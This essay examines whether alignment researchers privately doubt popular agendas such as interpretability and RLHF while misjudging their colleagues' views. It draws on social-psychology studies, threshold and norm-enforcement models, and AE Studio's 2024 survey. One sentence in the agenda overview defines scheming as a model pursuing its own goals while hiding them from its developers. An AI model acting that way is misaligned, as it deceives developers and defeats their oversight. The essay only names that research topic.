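# Pluralistic ignorance and unvoiced doubts about popular alignment research agendas

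## What is pluralistic ignorance, and what would count as a case of it in alignment research?

Pluralistic ignorance is a systematic error by members of a group about what the others privately think. Typically, many people doubt something but keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. Psychologists and sociologists have reported the pattern among students, prison guards and company directors. It is an open question whether it also occurs in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. If researchers underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts, they may keep putting careers and money into work that fewer of them believe in than they think.

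### Alignment research and its agendas

A research agenda is a line of work with its own problem, methods and account of how success would reduce risk from AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, hoping that developers could then spot a dangerous goal before the system acts on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers who study scheming look for signs that a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers.

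Doubt about an agenda usually concerns the last part of the definition, the account of how success would help. Someone can think RLHF works well on present chatbots but expect it to fail once systems produce work that human raters cannot judge. Another person can find interpretability fascinating as science but doubt that it will make any system safer.

According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism from Transformer, a growing share of this research happens inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Universities pay far less and have less computing power. Experienced researchers are still fairly few, but many people want to join them. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold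 in three years.

Federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations outside AI companies depend on private donors. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for tractable causes where money does the most good. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. Donors from the same circle pay for much of the training of new researchers, including the MATS program.

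Researchers publish mostly on preprint servers and on two linked websites, the public forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. New members of the Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing ones, and a job in alignment is not enough to get in. Many of them live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and Transformer describes a community where colleagues are often also close friends or partners. Anyone who criticises an agenda is therefore likely to know somebody who works on it.

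### Where the concept comes from

The American psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in his 1924 textbook *Social Psychology*. He reasoned that people need to know what their peers feel and do, but have to infer it from limited and sometimes misleading information. Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a book seven years later. Dale Miller's review of the research since then, *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), recounts the survey of college students behind that book. Most white fraternity members told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities to their fraternities, but they wrongly believed that most other members objected, and most of them consistently voted to keep minorities out.

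Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* explains that Katz and Allport asked each student at Syracuse University for their own opinion and for an estimate of the typical student's opinion. Researchers still measure pluralistic ignorance this way. The survey literature calls the first answer a first-order belief and the second a second-order belief; plainer names are "own view" and "guess about peers". If a representative sample answers both questions, the average own view is the correct answer to the second question, and a consistent gap between it and the average guess means the group is collectively mistaken about its own opinion.

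Pluralistic ignorance can only occur in a group, because it requires people across the group to misjudge their colleagues' views in the same direction. "Ignorance" here means a confident but mistaken belief about where the group stands, rather than uncertainty about it.

One way pluralistic ignorance can arise is that people in large groups see only some of the other members, and the ones they see most may be unusual. Richard Schanck, a student of Allport's, found such a case in a small community he called Elm Hollow. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Wardwell, 1999), summarises his findings. An outspoken church leader, "Mrs. Salt", voiced strict opinions, and hardly anyone contradicted her in public. In interviews, church members told Schanck that other members' private opinions were closer to Mrs. Salt's than their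 own were.

Pluralistic ignorance can also arise when everyone misreads behaviour that everyone can see. Miller and Cathy McFarland tested this by giving people a nearly incomprehensible paper to read before a discussion. Each reader could go and find the experimenter in case of "any really serious problems" with the text. Readers who sat alone predicted that 37% of the others would ask for help, but nobody did. Miller and McFarland then put readers in groups of three to eight and let only some of the groups ask for help. Again nobody asked, but people in the groups that could ask rated their own understanding lower, relative to the others', than people in the groups that couldn't. This suggests that people who could have asked put their own silence down to embarrassment and everyone else's down to comprehension, whereas silence meant little to people in groups where nobody could ask.

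### Drinking at Princeton

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance in 1993, about alcohol at Princeton University. Drinking was central to social life there. Most older students belonged to eating clubs, which served free alcohol from Thursday to Saturday. Prentice and Miller suspected that many students had misgivings about drinking, because they had nursed drunken roommates or had bad nights of their own, but hid their doubts to fit in.

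Their first survey asked students how comfortable they felt with Princeton students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average undergraduate felt. On a scale from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 11 (very comfortable), students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average undergraduate's at just above 7, according to Nautilus' *This Psychological Concept Could Be Shaping the Presidential Election* (2020). They also thought other students' opinions varied less than they actually did, an example of Allport's illusion of universality.

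That survey had two weaknesses. Every student answered the questions in the same order, and because "the average student" is vague, students may have fallen back on a stereotype. Prentice and Miller therefore ran a second study in which they varied the order and asked about the student's friends instead. Wardwell reports that the gap remained.

The third study followed second-year students from September to December, because they had already learned the campus norms but not yet settled their own habits. Over roughly eight weeks, the men's attitudes moved towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student, while the women's did not. If enough people adjust in this way, most will come to hold the view they had wrongly attributed to the majority, and a survey taken late enough would find no misperception.

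In their fourth study, Prentice and Miller looked at students' reactions to a new campus ban on beer kegs. Students believed that the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt their opinion was unusual offered to collect fewer signatures against the ban and to spend fewer hours discussing a protest. They were also less inclined to attend reunions or give money to the university later. These are correlations, so feeling unusual may have caused the alienation, or students who already felt alienated may have seen themselves as unusual.

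Other researchers had found a similar gap with more concrete questions. In 1986, H. Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz asked students to choose among five statements about drinking. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that almost two thirds picked a moderate statement as their own view and fewer than 20% picked either of the two more permissive ones, but over 60% picked one of those two as the general attitude on campus. Christine Schroeder and Prentice also ran an experiment with 452 first-year students. Some discussed the evidence that students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking, and the rest discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, among those who answered a follow-up questionnaire, the first group reported drinking less. This is better evidence that the misperception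 itself affected behaviour than any of the 1993 correlations, though it relies on self-reports.

The Princeton students' average of 5.3 is close to the middle of the scale. As a group, they were lukewarm about the drinking culture rather than secretly hostile to it, and they thought their peers liked it more. This is milder than the textbook summary of pluralistic ignorance, in which nobody believes and everybody thinks that everybody else does. A case in alignment research could be similarly mild, with researchers giving an agenda middling odds and supposing that their colleagues give it good ones.

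Company boards are a closer comparison to professionals judging technical work than students at parties are. Simply Psychology describes research by James Westphal and Michael Bednar, who found that directors privately doubted a struggling firm's strategy but assumed that their fellow directors had confidence in it. The directors didn't discuss their doubts, and firms kept poor strategies for longer than the directors individually thought wise.

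### What it is easily confused with

Researchers show the false consensus effect when they overestimate how many colleagues share their views. Suppose an interpretability team has five enthusiasts and five doubters. Each enthusiast guesses that eight of the ten are enthusiasts, and each doubter guesses two. Everyone is wrong, but the average guess is five, which is correct, so the team does not show pluralistic ignorance. If the enthusiasts had guessed nine and the doubters six, the average would be 7.5. People would still be projecting their own views onto others, and the team as a whole would now overestimate enthusiasm as well. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* stresses that the two errors can occur together. This is possible because false consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the average view and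 the average guess.

Self-censorship means withholding a view because of the expected consequences of stating it, and people can do that even when they know that others share the view. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said that researchers who expected a paper to fail that review wondered why they should start the project. If everyone on a team knows that the others hold back for the same reason, the team has a problem with candour, but its members are not mistaken about each other.

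Sincere deference is different from pluralistic ignorance. A trainee may work on interpretability because her mentor, who has read far more than she has, thinks it promising. If she says the same in private, she is hiding nothing, even if her whole cohort's opinion rests on the judgement of a few senior people. Deference can still prolong pluralistic ignorance. If the senior people only appear to agree, a newcomer who drops her doubts out of respect for their agreement is adjusting her view to match a consensus that doesn't exist, much as the Princeton men did.

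Open disagreement is the easiest of these to recognise. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Colleagues can read his criticism, answer it and take it into account. But they can't tell from it how many others agree with him, and many people can keep their opinions to themselves even during a loud public argument.

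### Four conditions

To say that alignment research is in a state of pluralistic ignorance about some agenda is to make four claims:

1. Many researchers privately doubt the agenda.
2. They withhold the doubt from colleagues.
3. Colleagues read the silence as support.
4. Colleagues therefore underestimate how common the doubt is.

Each condition needs its own evidence. An anonymous survey of respondents' own views could establish the first condition but not the second, because the doubters might be sharing their doubts with everyone who asks. A strict employer or nervousness about a grant application gives people a reason to keep quiet, but doesn't show that they had a doubt to voice.

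The third condition is the one people most readily take for granted. A researcher who says nothing about an agenda may support it, but may also be busy, work on something else, or feel unqualified to judge. Colleagues who know this will not take the silence as support. Those who know how OpenAI reviews publications have particular reason not to infer much from its staff's lack of criticism. In Miller and McFarland's experiment, too, people misread silence most when everyone had apparently been free to speak.

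For the fourth condition, a survey has to ask people for their own views and their guesses about their peers' views on the same question, and the respondents have to represent the group they are guessing about. AE Studio, a technology company, asked alignment researchers for both. Many psychologists subtract each person's own view from their guess to get a single score. *I Want to but I Won't* (Miyajima and Yamaguchi, 2017), a study of paternity leave in Japan, points out a flaw in this method. On the study's six-point scale, someone who feels strongly positive (6) and thinks others are slightly positive (4) scores minus two, but so does someone at 3 who puts others at 1. In a survey about an alignment agenda, an enthusiast who expects colleagues to be mildly supportive would get the same score as a mild sceptic who expects them to be strongly opposed.

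Even if researchers clearly underestimate how many of their peers doubt an agenda, the doubters may not have kept quiet. A 1972 study at Vassar College found that students thought their peers were more liberal than they were, and attributed the error to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff. Enthusiasts for an alignment agenda may likewise write most of the posts about it, so that a regular reader of LessWrong underestimates the number of doubters, even if those doubters speak freely in conversation. Publishing a count of researchers' opinions might correct this error, but protecting critics would do little. A few prolific critics can also make an agenda look less popular than it is.

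The size of the misperception matters as well. If 60 researchers in 100 silently doubt an agenda and their colleagues guess 60, the first two conditions hold but the guess is correct. If 15 doubt it and colleagues guess 5, the guess is far too low, but colleagues are still right that doubters are a minority. The doubters also have to share the same doubt. One researcher may think that interpretability will arrive too late to help, and another that it would arrive in time if people did it properly. A loose count would include both as sceptics, though each might argue against the other's doubt.

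## How can a group of doubters keep up the appearance of agreement?

A group can look united without anyone lying, even when most of its members have doubts. Each member who doubts an agenda decides whether to say so. Colleagues judge how common the doubt is by who speaks up and who doesn't, and that judgement affects whether the next doubter thinks it worth speaking up.

### From silence to a wrong count

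Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers doubt an agenda, and each doubter has a 10% chance of saying so where colleagues will notice. On average, 6 speak up. A colleague who counts 6 critics realises that some doubters keep quiet, but assumes that only half of doubters do. She concludes that 12 researchers doubt the agenda, when 60 do.

In general:

inferred share = true share × actual speaking rate ÷ assumed speaking rate

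Suppose 60% of a group have doubts but only 10% of the doubters voice them. A colleague who assumes that 50% of doubters speak up will estimate that 12% of the group have doubts (60% × 0.1 ÷ 0.5). If she had assumed the true rate of 10%, she would have arrived at 60%, so silence misleads only people who misjudge what share of doubters stay silent. If she had assumed 8%, she would have overestimated the doubters at 75%.

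Counting critics can't show which assumption is right, because a field with 60 doubters who speak 10% of the time and a field with 12 doubters who speak half the time both produce about 6 critics. Even the correct assumption gives the right estimate only on average. With 60 doubters and a 10% speaking rate, the number of critics will fall between 4 and 8 about seven times in ten, so a colleague who multiplies by ten could easily infer anywhere from 40 to 80 doubters.

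Some evidence suggests that listeners don't allow enough for people staying silent or pretending to agree. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) compared the views college students gave in private and in public on sensitive political questions. According to Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, the public statements were 30 to 50% less informative, and audiences lost still more information because they were partly naive about the pressure on the speakers. Students may shade their politics more than researchers shade their technical opinions, but a researcher's audience also has to work out how much to discount what it hears.

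The colleague could also compare the number of critics and supporters she hears from. If 10% of each side speaks, she hears 6 critics and 4 supporters and correctly infers that 60% have doubts. But if half of the 40 supporters speak, she hears 6 critics and 20 supporters, so only 23% of the people she hears from are critics. This imbalance can arise even if no doubter is afraid to speak, because people who work on an agenda support it in public every time they publish, whereas a doubter who works on something else has to go out of her way to write a critique.

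The error can then reinforce itself. Suppose that doubters who believe they are 12 in 100 become half as willing to speak. The speaking rate drops to 5%, and about 3 critics remain. A colleague who still assumes a rate of 50% now infers 6 doubters, although nobody has changed their mind about the agenda.

### Waiting for others to speak

A speaking threshold is the number or share of visible fellow critics a person needs before voicing a doubt, and it varies from one doubter to another. The idea comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His main example was riots, but he meant the idea to apply to any choice between two actions whose drawbacks depend on how many others take them, such as whether to join a strike or walk out of a boring lecture.

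A group of 100 doubters might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must speak before she will. The person with threshold 0 speaks unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first critic would speak and the other 99 would stay silent, because each of them needs at least two others to speak first. The two groups are almost identical, but an outsider would see widespread dissent in one and a lone crank in the other.

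Granovetter wrote the process as r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are at or below r. If 20% have voiced doubts, everyone with a threshold of 20% or less will have done so by the next step. The process stops once the share who have spoken equals the share whose thresholds have been met.

Small differences also matter in less contrived groups. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is slightly below 12.2, about 6 people act. If it is slightly above, nearly everybody does. He also imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of these crowds nobody has threshold 0, and in another 14% exactly one person does but nobody has threshold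 1. So in about half of them, at most one person acts. Two workshops that drew on the same pool of sceptical researchers could therefore go very differently by chance.

Friendships can change whether a person acts. In a crowd of 100 where 48 have acted, a person with a threshold of 50% would hold back if she gave everyone equal weight. But if 15 of her 20 friends there have acted and she counts each friend twice, she gets 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. In Granovetter's simulations of the evenly spread group, though, friendships usually stopped the chain of people joining in, and the most common outcome was that only one person acted.

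Granovetter's threshold model explains why doubters stay silent better than it explains why they misjudge what others think. It assumes that people are fully informed, so 99 doubters could know that everyone shares their doubts and still wait for someone else to speak first. They would be censoring themselves, but this would not be pluralistic ignorance because they would be right about what others think.

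### Why doubters criticise other doubters

Some people not only hide their doubts but also attack others who voice the same doubts. Centola, Willer and Macy proposed in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005) that they do this to look sincere. In one of their examples, a scholar pretends to admire a famous but incomprehensible author, worries that real admirers will see through the pretence, and so disparages people who fail to appreciate the author's genius. This gives others who can't follow the author another reason to pretend.

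To find out whether such behaviour could spread, Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 people on a grid. In the basic version, each person sees only the eight people around them. Five are committed believers who always follow the norm, which here might be praising an agenda. The other 995 privately oppose it, but less firmly. An opponent starts to comply when the share of neighbours pressing for the norm, minus the share pressing against it, exceeds the strength of the opponent's conviction, which is between 0 and 0.38. Before an opponent also presses others to comply, that difference must be 0.125 larger, the equivalent of one more neighbour.

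Suppose three believers sit together and press everyone around them to follow the norm. An opponent who borders on all three is under pressure from three of eight neighbours, or 0.375. This is enough to make nearly any opponent comply, and it makes those with a conviction below 0.25, about two thirds of opponents, press others too. Their neighbours then face pressure from several people and also give in. Eventually the believers can stop, because the opponents are enforcing the norm on one another.

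This happened only when the five believers were close together. When Centola and colleagues scattered them at random, or let everyone see the whole population, the norm didn't spread, because opponents could see how little support it had. Contact with distant parts of the population hindered the norm for a similar reason. Replacing more than about 1% of the ties between neighbours with ties to random people made the norm spread less often and less far, and replacing more than 10% stopped it from spreading at all. Adding five opponents as stubborn as the believers made no difference.

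In another version, opponents who had pressed others to comply for long enough came to believe in the norm. Support for it then collapsed, because the converts no longer had any opposition to hide and so stopped pressing others. Without that pressure, the remaining opponents stopped complying, and two thirds of the population was soon refusing.

The simulation assumes that people do this to look sincere, so that motive needs separate evidence. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested it in the laboratory in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). At a wine tasting, participants had to decide whether to agree with a group verdict that they had reason to doubt, and then judged their fellow participants. Those who had given in to the group publicly criticised the one person who dissented. The same happened when participants evaluated an academic text. A further experiment suggested that criticising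 a dissenter does make people look like genuine supporters. If so, a norm will have enforcers for as long as the group has insecure members, as Kim and Zuckerman Sivan explain in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*. But researchers can watch one another for years, which gives them more chances to notice a pretence than participants have in a laboratory session.

The right remedy depends on whether people actually punish dissent or only seem likely to. Willer and colleagues argue that pluralistic ignorance on its own is fragile. If doubters keep quiet only because they think they are alone, accurate information about the group's opinion could quickly end their silence. But if colleagues do attack critics, a doubter is right to expect an attack, and learning that the attackers share her doubts may not make her safer.

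### Strict and loose norms

In both the threshold model and the basic grid simulation, private opinions don't change, and people don't separately guess what their peers privately think. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) added changing private opinions and guesses about peers' private views. It also compared "tight" cultures, where norms are strict and dissent is penalized, with "loose" ones, where people tolerate deviation.

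In their model, people choose between supporting an old norm, supporting a new one and saying nothing. For a research field, the old norm could be endorsing an agenda and the new one questioning it. Each person has an own view, y, from −1 (firmly for the old norm) to 1 (firmly for the new one), and a guess about the average view of their peers, ỹ, on the same scale. A person supports the new norm openly if

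b − c + k₁y + k₂ỹ > 0

where b is the benefit of the new norm, c is the cost of speaking, k₁ is the weight people give to their own view and k₂ is the weight they give to what they think others want.

A researcher's guess about her peers can decide whether she voices a doubt. In an illustrative example, she has a fairly strong doubt (y = 0.6), no outside benefit from voicing it, a penalty of 0.2 for speaking, and weights of 0.5 each on her own view and her colleagues'. If she thinks her colleagues clearly favour the agenda (ỹ = −0.5), the sum is −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.15, and she says nothing. If she thinks they only lean towards it (ỹ = −0.1), the sum is 0.05, and she speaks. In a stricter setting, where she gives her own view a weight of 0.3 and her colleagues' a weight of 0.7, the sum is −0.09 even with the milder guess, and she keeps quiet.

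After each round, people update their own views and their guesses. Their own views shift towards what they have just done and what they see others doing. Their guesses shift towards their own views, because people tend to assume others are like them, and towards the average position of those who spoke. This average leaves out people who stayed silent, so people in the model make the same mistake as the colleague who heard 6 critics and 20 supporters and forgot about everyone else.

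Gavrilets and colleagues ran the model with 10,000 simulated people. The gap between average views and average guesses grew at first and then shrank. In loose cultures it peaked earlier and higher, while in tight ones it developed more slowly and lasted longer. By the end of the long runs it had vanished in both, although some people still kept quiet if speaking had serious downsides. In other runs, where people saw only part of the population, local misperceptions could persist.

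The gap could also arise when everybody spoke honestly. People are slow to notice when their peers' opinions change, and the first few people to change their minds hardly affect what the rest see. A run of disappointing results might turn many researchers against an agenda within a year, while their colleagues still assumed that opinion was the same as the year before. An up-to-date count of opinions would help more than protection for critics, as it would with the error that prolific enthusiasts can cause.

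Behaviour can also lag behind opinion. In a laboratory game described in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021), players had to weigh their own preference against a wish to side with the majority. Even after most players had come to share the minority's original preference, they could keep acting as if they were outnumbered.

Gavrilets and colleagues didn't fit their model to data, and they chose on theoretical grounds how strictness affects the weights. They cite a survey of 55 countries in which people in looser cultures misjudged one another's views on climate change more, and suggest that the survey took place when the gap in those countries was near its peak. But the opposite result would also have fit the model if the looser countries had already passed their peak. Testing a prediction about timing would require surveying the same population repeatedly.

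### Checking the models in a research field

The easiest part of this explanation to check is whether researchers mistake their colleagues' silence for agreement. A survey could ask researchers whether they doubt an agenda, whether they have said so publicly, how many colleagues they think doubt it, and what share of doubters they think would say so. The explanation gains support if doubters speak up less often than their colleagues assume, and if the researchers who most overestimate how often doubters speak up also most underestimate how many doubters there are. If researchers are about right about how often doubters speak up, any misperception must have another source.

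If people voice their doubts only once enough others have, a prominent critique should bring out further critics soon afterwards. But the critique may instead have persuaded them. Telling the two apart would require a private record from before the critique, such as an anonymous survey, showing that the later critics already had doubts. It would be simpler to ask people how many others would have to speak before they did, but they may not know.

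*The Emperor's Dilemma* suggests that some of the people who attack an agenda's critics privately agree with those critics, and that researchers with contacts in several groups judge the field's opinion more accurately than those who mix only with their own team. An ordinary survey could test the second prediction, but the first is much harder to test. Centola and colleagues concede that convincing evidence that a norm's supporters are pretending may be nearly impossible to find. Researchers are also expected to argue with one another, so a harsh reply to a critic usually has an innocent explanation.

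The models fit research worst in leaving out private conversation. People on the grid see only their neighbours' public behaviour, but researchers also talk privately with colleagues. *The Emperor's Dilemma* itself cites a counterexample, James Kitts's study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives. Residents overestimated support for the dietary rules, which many of them broke in private. But their perceptions were more accurate in cooperatives whose structure encouraged close local contact, because people admitted their lapses to friends.

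If doubters in alignment research confide in half of their close colleagues but voice their doubts publicly only 10% of the time, an assumed speaking rate of 50% is accurate for conversations with close colleagues but far too high for public forums. Newcomers and donors rely more on what people publish, so they would misjudge the level of doubt more than insiders would. Insiders could still be wrong about the rest of the field. If sceptics mostly befriend other sceptics, their conversations may lead them to overestimate how common doubt is.

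The models also mostly leave out learning from evidence, which is the main purpose of research. A student can dislike heavy drinking without consulting any data, but a researcher's view of interpretability may change because an experiment failed. A field can also look united because researchers sincerely defer to better-informed colleagues. Researchers also have more than the two or three options the models give them. They can publish a paper with many caveats, criticise one method while praising the agenda, or move to another line of work and let their colleagues draw conclusions from that.

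## Do alignment researchers misjudge what their peers believe?

In early 2024, AE Studio asked alignment researchers which research directions they found promising and which they thought their colleagues found promising. The two sets of answers matched closely. This is the most direct evidence on whether researchers misjudge one another's opinions of popular agendas, and it suggests they don't. The same researchers did misjudge their colleagues' views on other questions, such as how soon to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

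### The questions

AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers through an online form, which nearly all of them filled in after seeing a post on LessWrong, and about 250 effective altruists through a similar form. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the last part of each form contained pairs of statements. Respondents first rated statements like "I think X" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Later they rated statements like "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X".

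Most of the alignment respondents were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research, and 18% of the sample said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

### Researchers knew which agendas were popular

Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Attempts to control present-day models, for example by training deception out of them, came next. Respondents were less enthusiastic about plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, such as designs with provable safety guarantees. They guessed that the community would rank these approaches in the same order. In a comment on the results, MATS reported similar priorities among its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024, so the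 ranking probably isn't unique to AE Studio's respondents.

AE Studio did not find that researchers rated interpretability lower on an anonymous form than they expected their colleagues to. That pattern should have appeared if many of them were only pretending to be enthusiastic about interpretability.

But the questions were too coarse to detect some kinds of hidden doubt, because respondents rated broad groups of agendas. One item combined work on deception, model edits, value alignment and goal robustness. AE Studio also reports interpretability and evaluations together, so someone who admires evaluations but has lost faith in interpretability would be hard to spot.

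"Promising" is also a relative word. A researcher who gives interpretability a 10% chance of substantially reducing risk, and every other agenda 5%, might well call interpretability promising. If she believes her colleagues give it a 50% chance, she will say that they find it promising too. Her two answers agree, although she thinks her colleagues are five times as confident as she is. If most of them also privately give it 10%, the group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance that these questions can't detect.

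AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. The survey didn't test this.

### Where their guesses were wrong

Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. They made a similar mistake about their colleagues' views on superintelligent AI.

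Respondents also misjudged their peers' views on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. They generally rejected the statements that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities and that the two kinds of work are "mutually exclusive goals", but predicted that the community would agree with both. AE Studio's explanation is that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research can hardly speed them up. Another possibility is that people who worry about speeding up AI write about it more than people who don't. Two respondents complained that these questions were unclear, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

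The third error was about what makes a person most effective. Respondents overestimated how highly their colleagues valued intelligence and underestimated how highly they valued a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), AE Studio's separate account of the alignment results, puts the overestimate at about 2.5 times. However, the joint account of both surveys gives that figure for effective altruists and describes the error among alignment researchers as less dramatic.

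Finally, more than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should become more multidisciplinary, while their guesses about the community were more lukewarm.

These errors could affect which agendas people choose, even though none of them is about whether a particular agenda will work. For example, a researcher who wrongly believes her colleagues expect AGI within five years may decide that no one would support a slow theoretical project.

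### Did they know that others doubted the field?

Most respondents did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. They also thought current work covered the range of plausible approaches poorly. These answers show widespread private doubt about the field as a whole, but not that any one agenda is unpopular, because a researcher can consider interpretability the most promising agenda and still expect the field to fail.

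If respondents did not realise that their colleagues shared this doubt, and mostly guessed that the community thought it was on track, this would be the survey's strongest sign of hidden doubt. Berg and colleagues use this statement to illustrate their paired questions, but they discuss only respondents' own views on it. The project's code repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, includes the anonymised answers, so anyone can compare those views with respondents' guesses about the community without running a new survey.

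On a related question, AE Studio did report both respondents' own views and their guesses about their colleagues' views. Respondents were more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be, which is the opposite of hidden doubt. Significant progress is a lower bar than solving the problem, so this doesn't show what they guessed about the harder question. But it fits with two of the other errors, which also made the community seem more worried than the survey found it to be. Respondents thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner, and worried more about advancing capabilities, than respondents themselves did.

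In the form's comments, some people described the community as small, insular and too dependent on a few thought leaders, and worried that it had no good way to correct its own mistakes. AE Studio had strong opinions on these subjects, so it had a language model summarise the comments. The summary includes the complaints but not how many people made them, and people may make the same complaints openly.

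### Who answered, and whom they had in mind

In the discussion under AE Studio's results, one commenter said he had abandoned the survey partway through because it was long and asked questions that didn't interest him. He guessed that busy, established researchers would also skip a long form from a little-known company, which would make the "alignment researchers" and "org leaders" in the results more junior than readers imagine. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed about two dozen organisations where respondents worked.

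The reply shows that most respondents did alignment research, but not that they were typical, since one respondent was enough to put OpenAI on the list. Some opinions also seem to vary with experience. Another reader filtered the data and found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio says its main results hold up under filters like this, but filtering can't correct for the missing opinions of people who didn't respond.

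A junior sample makes it especially hard to tell whether respondents misjudge their peers. Someone asked about "the alignment community as a whole" may think of senior researchers at Anthropic and people who write popular LessWrong posts. If those people did expect AGI within five years, respondents who had them in mind guessed correctly, even though their guesses didn't match the views of the people surveyed.

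As an incentive, AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, which it defined as a researcher with current grant funding. The donations totalled $3,720, enough for 93 people rather than the 125 in the sample, but the eligibility rule and a cut-off date could explain the difference. According to *Survey for alignment researchers*, the post that recruited participants, donations stopped for responses after 9 March, and Berg wrote that the form would stay open until the analysis was finished. If 80% of 124 respondents had funding, about 99 were eligible, so only about six of them need to have answered after the cut-off.

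The incentive may still have affected who took part. AI Safety Camp, a training programme that had publicly said it needed money, received 37 of the 93 donations. One participant said he heard about the survey in the programme's chat group and filled it in largely for the donation, although he wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. But only seven respondents said they were involved with the programme, so its members can't account for most of the sample.

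AE Studio also had a stake in the results. It pursues "neglected approaches" to alignment, as its write-up discloses, and the finding that current research leaves gaps supports its case. A loaded statement would probably affect both respondents' own views and their guesses about peers, so such wording would be a bigger problem for the claim that researchers doubt the field than for the claim that they misjudge one another. But AE Studio also chose to discuss the mismatches it found most relevant, so they are a poor guide to how often researchers misjudge their peers.

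The answers also date from early 2024, and researchers have had plenty of reasons since then to revise their views on "the next five years." Many people have joined the field in that time, and the data include neither their views nor their guesses about what their peers believe.

### How a survey can create or hide a gap

Uneven response rates can make a survey show pluralistic ignorance where there is none, or hide it where it exists. Suppose that 40% of alignment researchers doubt an agenda and that respondents correctly guess 40%. If doubters are more likely to respond and make up 60% of the sample, respondents will appear to underestimate doubt by 20 percentage points. Now suppose that 60% of the field doubt the agenda and respondents guess 40%. If doubters are less likely to respond and make up only 40% of the sample, the guess will look correct even though it is 20 points too low. AE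 Studio's result on agendas could be an error of this second kind if enthusiasts for popular agendas were more likely to respond, though there is no direct evidence that they were.

AE Studio's survey of effective altruists may contain an error of the first kind. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but predicted that other effective altruists would put AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival first. A researcher from Rethink Priorities, which regularly surveys effective altruists, objected in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Rethink Priorities' larger survey included more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations, and AI risk was among their top priorities. AE Studio's respondents may therefore have guessed correctly about the movement but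 been an unusual sample of it.

AE Studio answered that the two surveys had asked different questions. Someone who calls every cause promising still can't put them all first when dividing up money. AE Studio considered its own results informative, but said it would give Rethink Priorities' results more weight in decisions about priorities. The dispute doesn't settle what effective altruists think, but it shows that a gap between respondents' own views and their guesses about their peers' views can appear either because they misjudged their peers or because the survey missed some of those peers.

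The answer scale can also create a gap. Suppose all 100 members of a group know that 60 of them somewhat agree with a statement and 40 somewhat disagree. If asked what the community as a whole believes, they could all reasonably tick "somewhat agree", which is 4 on the five-point scale. Their own views average 3.2, so they would appear to overestimate agreement by 0.8 points even though they all know the exact numbers. If they all ticked the middle option because the group is divided, they would appear to underestimate agreement slightly.

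This could explain the result on multidisciplinary work, where a small majority agreed and the guesses were lukewarm. It explains the AGI result poorly, because there respondents misjudged which side the majority was on. AE Studio suggests that a future survey could ask people to predict the full distribution of answers.

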